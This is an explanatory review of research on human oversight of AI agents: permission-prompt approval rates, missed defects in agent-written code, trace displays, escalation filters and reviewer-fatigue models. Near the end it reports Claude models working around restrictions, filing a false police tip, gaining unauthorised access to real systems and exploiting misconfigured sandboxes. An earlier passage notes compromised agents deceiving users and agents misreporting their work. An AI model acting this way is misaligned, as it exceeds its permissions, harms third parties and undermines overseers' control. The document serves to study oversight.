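Some approvals were also not really mistakes. In this group, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People may have welcomed the call.

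For a second group, a model screened the actions first, letting eight run and escalating the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked only 54% of the overreaching actions, though it should have done better than the first group if people object more readily when bad cases are common. Overreach was common in both groups and neither had time to get tired, so escalation might still help where bad actions are rare.

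A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves when prompted. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, yet blocked only 40% of the overreach, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. Yan could not establish why, but people who have just written rules may feel that they have already been careful. Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people more careful with the rest. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

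### Checking finished code

Many people who work with coding agents pay little attention to individual commands and check the result instead. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted an AI's work without evaluating it. One described checking carefully at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some knowingly checked less when the work mattered little, while others noticed they were doing so only when something went wrong. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

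In the experiment that followed, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which passed the automated checks supplied with the task. In the remaining two it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

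Participants "readily identified" the visible failures, which is unsurprising because they were supposed to get a passing result before handing in the code. They found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect. Tasks took 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

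Participants rarely missed defects because they did nothing. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the supplied checks, for instance by running the code or asking the agent to review it. Much of this activity could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

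Participants produced this kind of revealing evidence in 35 tasks, but in five of those they saw it without realising what it meant. A manager who looked at activity logs would have thought nearly everyone in the experiment was reviewing diligently.

Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

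### Showing people what the agent did

A reviewer can miss a problem because the approval prompt leaves out the information they need to notice it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so a careful reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

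Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Twenty people used each of four displays:

| Display | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
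| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Between the first display and the last, people became better at telling bad requests from good ones (sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) and readier to refuse (the criterion, c, fell from about 0.75 to 0.2). Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The final step only reorganised them, and its effect was uncertain. The estimated change in bad approvals was −7.9 percentage points, with a range from −19.7 to +3.8. The last display also takes longer to read, so two hundred decisions a day would take about 111 minutes, compared with 54 for the first.

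More information does not always help, though. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied the trace, the record of steps an agent shows so that users can check how it reached an answer. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, participants used the unmodified agent. One task was to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and three of the users noticed.

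The second study compared ways of summarising the trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and tested it against the ordinary display. Half the answers participants reviewed were wrong. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that both came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants accepted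 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but their average confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new one.

One redesign helped reviewers catch more problems and the other did not, possibly because the two drew their information from different sources. Hossain and colleagues gave participants accurate statements about what had happened, modelled on the output of a monitor that ignores the agent's account. The checklist relied on the agent's account, so reviewers saw a green tick when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement.

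### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested live supervision on websites that used dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. Each of the 16 sites contained one, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on another eight. They supervised by watching recordings of Operator at work. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement.

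Averaged over the 16 sites, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% when supervising. Supervisors did better on ten sites and worse on two, and everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions on the other four. The results for single sites are uncertain because each had only roughly 11 people per condition.

When Tang and colleagues ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and paused to ask the user at the other five. Nearly all the supervisors' failures were on those five sites. Supervisors avoided the manipulation there 54% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. Being asked at the right moment may well have helped, but supervisors still failed to avoid the manipulation almost half the time.

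Supervisors also succeeded partly because they stopped tasks whenever the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Every site contained a manipulation, so the experiment could not measure how much legitimate work this caution would have interrupted.

Supervising the agent seems to have narrowed what people looked at. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent made its choices.

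The deception can come from the agent itself. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and fewer than one in ten noticed.

### Which experiments measured a decline

Most of these experiments recorded how much people caught, without testing whether they caught less as they went on.

| Experiment | How often something was wrong | Problems caught | Change over time |
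|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% | 17% early, 5% late, in different people |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% | Not measured |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 requests | 45% | Not measured |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks, visible ones in 2 more | 39% of silent defects | 28% in the first round, 51% in the second |
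| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, ordinary trace | Half of answers | 54% | Not measured |
| Tang and colleagues, supervising | Every website | 85% | Not measured |

In every row except Anthropic's, something was wrong in at least a third of cases. Dangerous commands are surely much rarer in ordinary work, and the prevalence experiments suggest that people would catch a smaller share of them there. Hossain and colleagues make the same point about their own figures and recommend that future studies vary how often something is wrong.

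Dissanayake and colleagues tested the same people twice. After the first three tasks, they showed participants how well their solutions had performed, and some then suspected a trap. In the second round, participants did extra checks about as often as before, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice may have contributed to the improvement. The result also fits the experiment by Robison and colleagues, in which regular feedback nearly removed the vigilance decrement. Such feedback is hard to provide in real work, since a developer who approves a harmful command may not find out for weeks.

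A visible failure may also sharpen people's attention for a short time. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This could mean that a single success is enough to make people relax again, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and some silent defects were far harder to find than others. Across all tasks, participants fixed close to 40% of silent defects whether or not they had seen a visible failure earlier in the round.

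Interviews and a very small observational study also provide evidence of decline. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), researchers observed four software engineers, who became less engaged as a task progressed. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to step back as their confidence in the agent grew, although one had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Stepping back from an agent that has earned some trust can be a sensible use of time, and interviews cannot show how many mistakes people then missed.

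## What records of review in use show

Hospitals, software companies and AI developers log what reviewers do at work. These logs cover many more decisions than an experiment can, and the reviewers have real patients or real code to protect. But a log usually records only what someone approved or rejected. Most of these records are hard to interpret because they don't show how many cases were bad, which an experimenter knows from having planted them.

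### Prescribing alerts that doctors override

Hospital prescribing software checks each order against the patient's record and alerts the prescriber to problems such as an allergy or two drugs that interact badly. A few alerts are hard stops, but prescribers can override the rest, and they often do. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) cites a review in which the override rate ranged from 49% to 96% across studies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports almost the same range in 23 studies.

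Bell and colleagues observed 18 healthcare professionals on three heart wards in a London hospital. The paper's abstract reports that prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts, but its table lists only 119 alerts, of which they overrode 77 (65%). They overrode 80% of alerts during ward rounds, when the team moves from bed to bed and junior staff type in the prescriptions, compared with 51% at other times.

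One alert asked prescribers to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. They overrode it 14 times out of 15 on ward rounds, but only 6 times out of 19 at other times. They said they usually did these assessments in the afternoon, because the round would move on before they could finish one. Prescribers who overrode the alert in the morning may therefore still have done the assessment later.

Habit also contributed. The clot alert came up for every medicine, and one doctor admitted to "clicking without sometimes looking" after a run of prescriptions. Inattention can block a legitimate action as well as let a bad one through. The same doctor once forgot to press the override button, so a patient did not get the potassium the doctor had meant to prescribe.

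An override can be correct, because the alert may be wrong or the doctor may already have allowed for the problem. Suppose the software raises 100 alerts and 10 of them point to a real danger. A perfect prescriber overrides only the other 90. A prescriber who overrides 90 at random has the same override rate but heeds, on average, only one of the 10 alerts about real dangers. To tell these prescribers apart, someone has to check the patients' records.

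*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined overrides of drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospitals had already refined their rules to reduce false alarms, yet prescribers overrode 60% of nearly 25,000 alerts over three years. The researchers checked eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate. The other 158 included drug combinations that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage the heart. Because the sample included only prescribers with the highest override rates, the 68% may not apply to others.

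Even an appropriate override may depend on follow-up that never happens. Prescribers gave "will monitor as recommended" as their reason for 121 of the appropriate overrides, but the records showed the monitoring in only 43 of them.

The share of appropriate overrides also varies widely by type of alert. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, it was at least 63% for allergy alerts but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. If nearly every override of an alert is appropriate, the hospital should fix the alert, because urging doctors to take it more seriously would mostly waste their time.

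If software escalates only unusual cases to a person, that person may still dismiss most of them. Prescribing software already selects which cases to interrupt doctors about, and doctors still dismiss most of its alerts, often with good reason.

Alerts that doctors mostly dismiss can still be useful, since a doctor who overrides 90 out of 100 changes the decision on the other ten. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. The share was lower among the randomised trials, at 8 of 13, and most of the studies did not meet the review's quality criteria.

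### Approval rates for coding agents

A much larger share of permission prompts than of prescribing alerts should be harmless, because a prompt appears whenever an action is of a kind that needs permission, while an alert appears when the software has found a possible problem. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, slightly less than the 99% that a perfect reviewer would approve if 1% of requests were bad.

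Three very different reviewers could all have a 97% approval rate. Out of 1,000 requests, 10 of them bad, each rejects 30:

| Reviewer | Bad requests rejected (of 10) | Harmless requests rejected (of 990) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything, but is overcautious | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| Catches half | 5 | 25 | 50% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 0.3 | 29.7 | 3% |

The rejection rate is R = pH + (1 − p)F, where p is the prevalence of bad requests, H is the catch rate and F is the false-block rate. The catch rate therefore cannot exceed R/p. If users reject 3% of requests, they could be catching every bad one as long as no more than 3% of requests are bad. If 10% were bad, they could be catching at most 30% of them. The approval rate alone cannot give a tighter limit. If real users caught dangerous commands at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's paid testers, only one or two of the 30 rejections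 in the table would be catches.

Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. It contrasts this with plans, which describe how the agent intends to carry out a task and which users reject 39% of the time. But people reject a plan because they would do the job differently or because the agent has misunderstood them, and these problems are surely far more common than dangerous commands. The gap shows that users don't approve everything the agent proposes, but it doesn't show that they read plans more carefully.

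Independent data also suggest that developers are demanding about an agent's work, even if they approve its commands by reflex. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users corrected the agent, rejected its output or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message. They interrupted it in another 4.5%. Users saved only 59% of the code that agents produced to their projects.

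Many users also switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic's figures for June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing approval for some kind of shell command. Many of these approvals were very broad. For example, some allowed any Python program, which can do nearly anything a shell command can. 62% of users had either run the agent without permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

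The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see. A user who approves all routine commands in advance sees fewer prompts, and presumably riskier ones, so their approval rate might fall even if they review no more carefully. Someone who still answers a prompt for every directory listing has a high rate almost automatically. Comparing approval rates between teams or over time can therefore mislead unless the settings are the same.

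*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends recording measures including how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It describes a test in which reviewers receive harmless but materially wrong proposals, and the system blocks the actions before they take effect. Because the organisation knows how many errors it planted, it can calculate the share that reviewers catch. Planted cases might also help reviewers find real ones, as they did in the visual search experiments by Becker and colleagues.

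Records of harm are more useful than records of approval, and Anthropic has published some. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with the permission checker, 2.4% did.

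The comparison favours the checker, but users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than the other, the two figures would differ even if harm were equally common in both.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

Experienced users who stop answering prompts may still be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

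Anthropic concludes that experienced users, who let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, may still be overseeing it. This may take better judgement than approving each step. On this view, requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer.

But the rise in interruptions could have more mundane causes. A user who answers prompts can stop the agent by rejecting one instead of interrupting. Without prompts, interrupting is the only way to object, so interruptions could rise even if users objected less often overall. Turns may also last longer without prompts, which leaves more time to interrupt each one. Finally, users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may differ from those who left earlier.

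The increase is also small compared with the drop in approvals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

A fall in interventions would be just as hard to interpret. Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

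Interrupting also requires someone to be watching at the right moment. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest one in a thousand ran for over 45 minutes. Mackworth's participants, who watched a clock hand for skips, began missing far more of them in less time than that. The agent can reduce the burden by stopping to ask, and on complex tasks Claude Code did so more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not have asked at the right moments.

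A model classified nearly a million agent actions by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four that nobody could undo afterwards. People also seemed less involved in harder work. Signs of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones, although the classification would have missed any review that happened later, outside the conversation.

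### More code than people can review

When a software developer proposes a change, called a pull request, a colleague usually reads it before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled, and the share that the company later reversed, or "reverted", did not rise. The researchers estimate that in April 2026, AI use had multiplied pull requests by 1.8 and reverts by 1.4.

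Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level over the same period, people reviewed about 38% more of them, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly fivefold. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting more work skip human review, not by reviewing faster.

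This suggests that more volume and less human review do not automatically make software worse. After the order to double output, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same developers and took longer to review, so the remaining reviewers don't appear to have approved them without scrutiny.

But reverts are a crude measure of quality. A team reverts a change only if someone notices a problem and finds it easier to undo the change than to repair it, so a security flaw might stay in the code for years. The share of pull requests accepted also held steady, but it might have done so because reviewers had become less demanding. And the company replaced part of the human review with AI review rather than simply removing it. The result therefore somewhat supports moving review to machines, but it provides little evidence of how closely the remaining human reviewers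 were reading.

A larger set of records is less reassuring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter since early 2024. Throughout the period, people other than the change's author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of the changes with one. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by about half.

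Fewer comments per line could mean that reviewers were skimming, but equally careful reviewers would also leave fewer per line on longer changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests had about 56% more lines. A reviewer who left the same number of comments on a change that much longer would leave 36% fewer per line. Comments also fell on changes with no trace of AI, although some of those changes probably contained unlabelled AI-written code.

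Code that only an agent has written may need the closest reading. Agents wrote at least 99% of the saved code in 41% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. Users kept 65% of the agent's output in these sessions, compared with 56% when they had written some of the code themselves. An automated scanner found about 3.2 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in the agent-written code as in the jointly written code. Baumann and colleagues point out that users may have kept more because the code suited them better or because they checked it less. The higher vulnerability rate makes the second explanation harder to dismiss, but the projects people hand over entirely to an agent may also differ from those they share with one.

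*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and a quarter had used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Interviews suggested that growing review volume was driving this. A reviewer who relies on an AI summary may miss whatever it omits or gets wrong, as with the checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested.

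### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Bainbridge worried that people who monitor automation would lose the skill to take over from it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss among clinicians in only one study. That study was about colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

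*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) draws on records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After its introduction, the software was on some days and off others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

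Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, in examinations done without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those assisted by AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that this extra work might explain the drop. The records did not include how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so the researchers could not check whether doctors had started to hurry.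 The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. A heavier workload or a change in patients would have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 28 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be closer to complacency than to the slow loss of ability Bainbridge described, and it might be easier to reverse.

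A Norwegian trial points the same way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
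|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences in patients, the researchers found no significant difference between the first and last phases in either group. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The trial could have missed a modest loss among the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Neither study covers anyone who has relied on AI for many years.

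### Actions found only afterwards

Reviewers see some actions only after they are over. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and in the company's own work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

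In July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*. Approval fatigue cannot explain this delay. Logs let people review an action later, but a person or program still has to look for the problem.

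The volume of records makes that difficult. An earlier Anthropic review, in July 2026, covered more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). At one minute each, reading them would take 2,350 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person. The review found that models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Isolating the test environment was supposed to make constant watching unnecessary, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected to the internet.

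Anthropic has since automated more of this work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other programs search the transcripts of past tests. These searches found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach outside systems, but they did find misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited. After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

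## A model of review with limited attention

If reviewers catch less as they handle more cases, every case sent to a person makes that person slightly worse at the cases that follow. Software that escalates a great deal could then let more danger through than software that escalates less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for a coding agent. A filter gives each of the agent's actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and escalates the rest to a person. The chance that this person stops a dangerous action depends only on how many actions they have reviewed:

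r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

- ℓ is the action's place in the reviewer's session, so it is 30 for the thirtieth review.
- r(ℓ) is the reviewer's reliability at that point, meaning the probability of stopping the action if it is dangerous.
- C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before reliability starts to fall.
- s is the reliability lost with each review after that, which Turan sets at 0.02.
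- r_min is the floor below which reliability never falls, set at 0.2.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls to 90% at the 30th review, 50% at the 50th, and the 20% floor from the 65th onward.

### Thirty reviews or a hundred

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the filter escalates 30, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Average reliability over 30 reviews is 0.99, so the reviewer catches about 8.9 of the 9. If the filter instead escalates all 100 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly, average reliability drops to 0.56, and the reviewer does more than three times as many reviews but catches only about 5.6 of the 10 dangerous actions.

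This depends on the filter. Every dangerous action that it leaves out of the 30 runs without review:

| Dangerous actions among the 30 escalated | Caught when 30 are escalated | Caught when all 100 are escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 5.6 |

Full review works better if the filter finds five or fewer of the dangerous actions. Picking 30 actions at random would find three on average, so the filter has to do about twice as well as chance to be worth using. That is not hard for ordinary mistakes, but a filter could easily do worse on a kind of danger its designers didn't anticipate.

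The extra 70 reviews do harm only because some of them come before the dangerous actions. If the reviewer could take the 30 flagged actions first and then the other 70, they would catch about 9.3 dangerous actions on average, more than under either option above. Someone reading a queue of finished code changes can sort it this way, but a developer answering permission prompts mostly can't, because the agent needs each answer before it can go on.

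The formula also doesn't account for breaks. Four fresh reviewers checking 25 actions each would catch all ten dangerous ones, as would one reviewer whose attention fully recovered after every 25. So in this model, the case against full review applies only when one person does it all in one sitting, and an organisation can avoid the problem by adding staff.

### Turan's 125 actions

Turan ran the model on 125 deliberately hard actions that a coding agent might propose. Of these, 54 were ambiguous, such as installing a package, and 23 were disguised or hostile, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest.

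A dangerous action could get through because the filter never escalated it or because the simulated reviewer was too tired to stop it. Turan varied the filter's threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest through:

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
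| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating only some actions instead of all of them cut the share of dangerous actions let through by 13 to 17 percentage points. The best setting still escalated far more actions than the reviewer had capacity for, such as 80 actions for a capacity of 10. This is because even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops one dangerous action in five, which is better than letting a doubtful action run without review.

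The 64% to 72% escalation rate is not a suitable target for a real system, because two-thirds of the test actions (83 of 125) were dangerous and a good filter had to escalate about that many. When only 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, the best rate could be far lower.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. It labeled 87 of the actions safe in the pragmatic role and only 45 in the cautious one. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These reviewers were simulated too, but real colleagues might well disagree as much about whether an agent may install a package without being asked.

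### Earlier models of tired or busy reviewers

Turan does not claim to have invented any of this. Computer scientists have worked for years on *learning to defer*, training a system to make decisions and to recognise which ones to hand to a person. Most of that work treats the person as equally accurate all day.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases it has sent to the reviewer. The reviewer's accuracy first rises with this count, as they warm up, and then falls along an S-shaped curve. The reviewer recovers only between sessions. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to hand over within a fixed budget, so it can learn to save a fresh reviewer for the cases that need one.

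Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on sorting photographs into 100 categories, and measured accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between person and AI. When the simulated person tired quickly, FALCON reached 72.4%, against 67.4% for the best method that ignored fatigue. When the person hardly tired, its lead shrank to 0.8 percentage points. Modelling fatigue seems to be worthwhile only when reviewers tire considerably.

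Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, modelled limited capacity instead. Their system, DeCCaF, divides suspicious bank account applications among nine simulated fraud analysts and an AI model. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each application, then finds the best assignment in which nobody exceeds a set number of cases. Missing a fraud costs more than rejecting an honest customer, about 18 times as much in the central scenario. DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. However, the simulation doesn't model any decline in analysts' accuracy as they review more cases.

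In other models, too much escalation causes delay rather than mistakes. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a social network where posts wait for a human moderator. Their rule sends a post to the queue only if the expected harm of letting software decide outweighs the delay the post would add. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, add an AI system whose reliability changes over time. The best policy escalates less as the backlog grows and more when the AI gets worse. Beyond a certain volume, no policy can keep both the errors and the queue under control.

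Delay matters a lot for a harmful post, which may stay visible while it waits for review. It matters less for permission prompts, where the danger is that the user clears the queue without reading it. A queueing model that assumes reviewers are always right cannot represent this danger.

### How much depends on the curve

Turan says that the result follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people. Nobody fitted the formula to data. With a different curve, the same arithmetic can lead to the opposite recommendation.

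To check FALCON against real behaviour, Zhang and colleagues used a 1997 study in which mammogram readers' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. If we apply that decline to the worked example and assume for simplicity that it was steady, escalating 30 actions, 9 of them dangerous, catches about 6.9 dangerous actions, while escalating all 100 catches about 7.2. Full review therefore catches more unless the filter finds all ten dangerous actions. A reviewer who loses 12 percentage points is still useful at the hundredth case, whereas Turan's reviewer has lost 80 points long before then.

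In models where reviewers don't tire, the best policy can be to review every action. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), each review has a fixed cost and each unreviewed action has an expected harm, which grows as errors build on one another. For a low-stakes agent, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. Once the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, it is best to review them all.

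*READY or Not* (2026) examines rules for deciding when a business can let an agent act alone. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to review. A worse reviewer therefore leads to more review in this model but less in Turan's, where the extra work is what makes the reviewer worse.

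Turan's other generous assumption is that a fresh reviewer never misses anything. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Multiplying every value of r by 0.17 reduces the catches in the worked example to about 1.5 for 30 escalations and 0.9 for 100. Selective escalation still catches more, but more than eight of the ten dangerous actions get through either way, so choosing the right number of escalations can't make up for a reviewer who rarely recognises danger.

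The formula also leaves out two effects that would probably strengthen the case for a filter. First, people miss more when bad cases are rare, and in the example only 10% of the full stream is dangerous, compared with 30% of the filtered actions. Second, the dangerous actions that a filter misses may also be harder for people to spot. In the formula, reliability depends only on the reviewer's workload, so these actions are as easy to spot as any others. But Anthropic's testers did worse on the commands that its checker had missed, so full review may add fewer catches than the formula implies.

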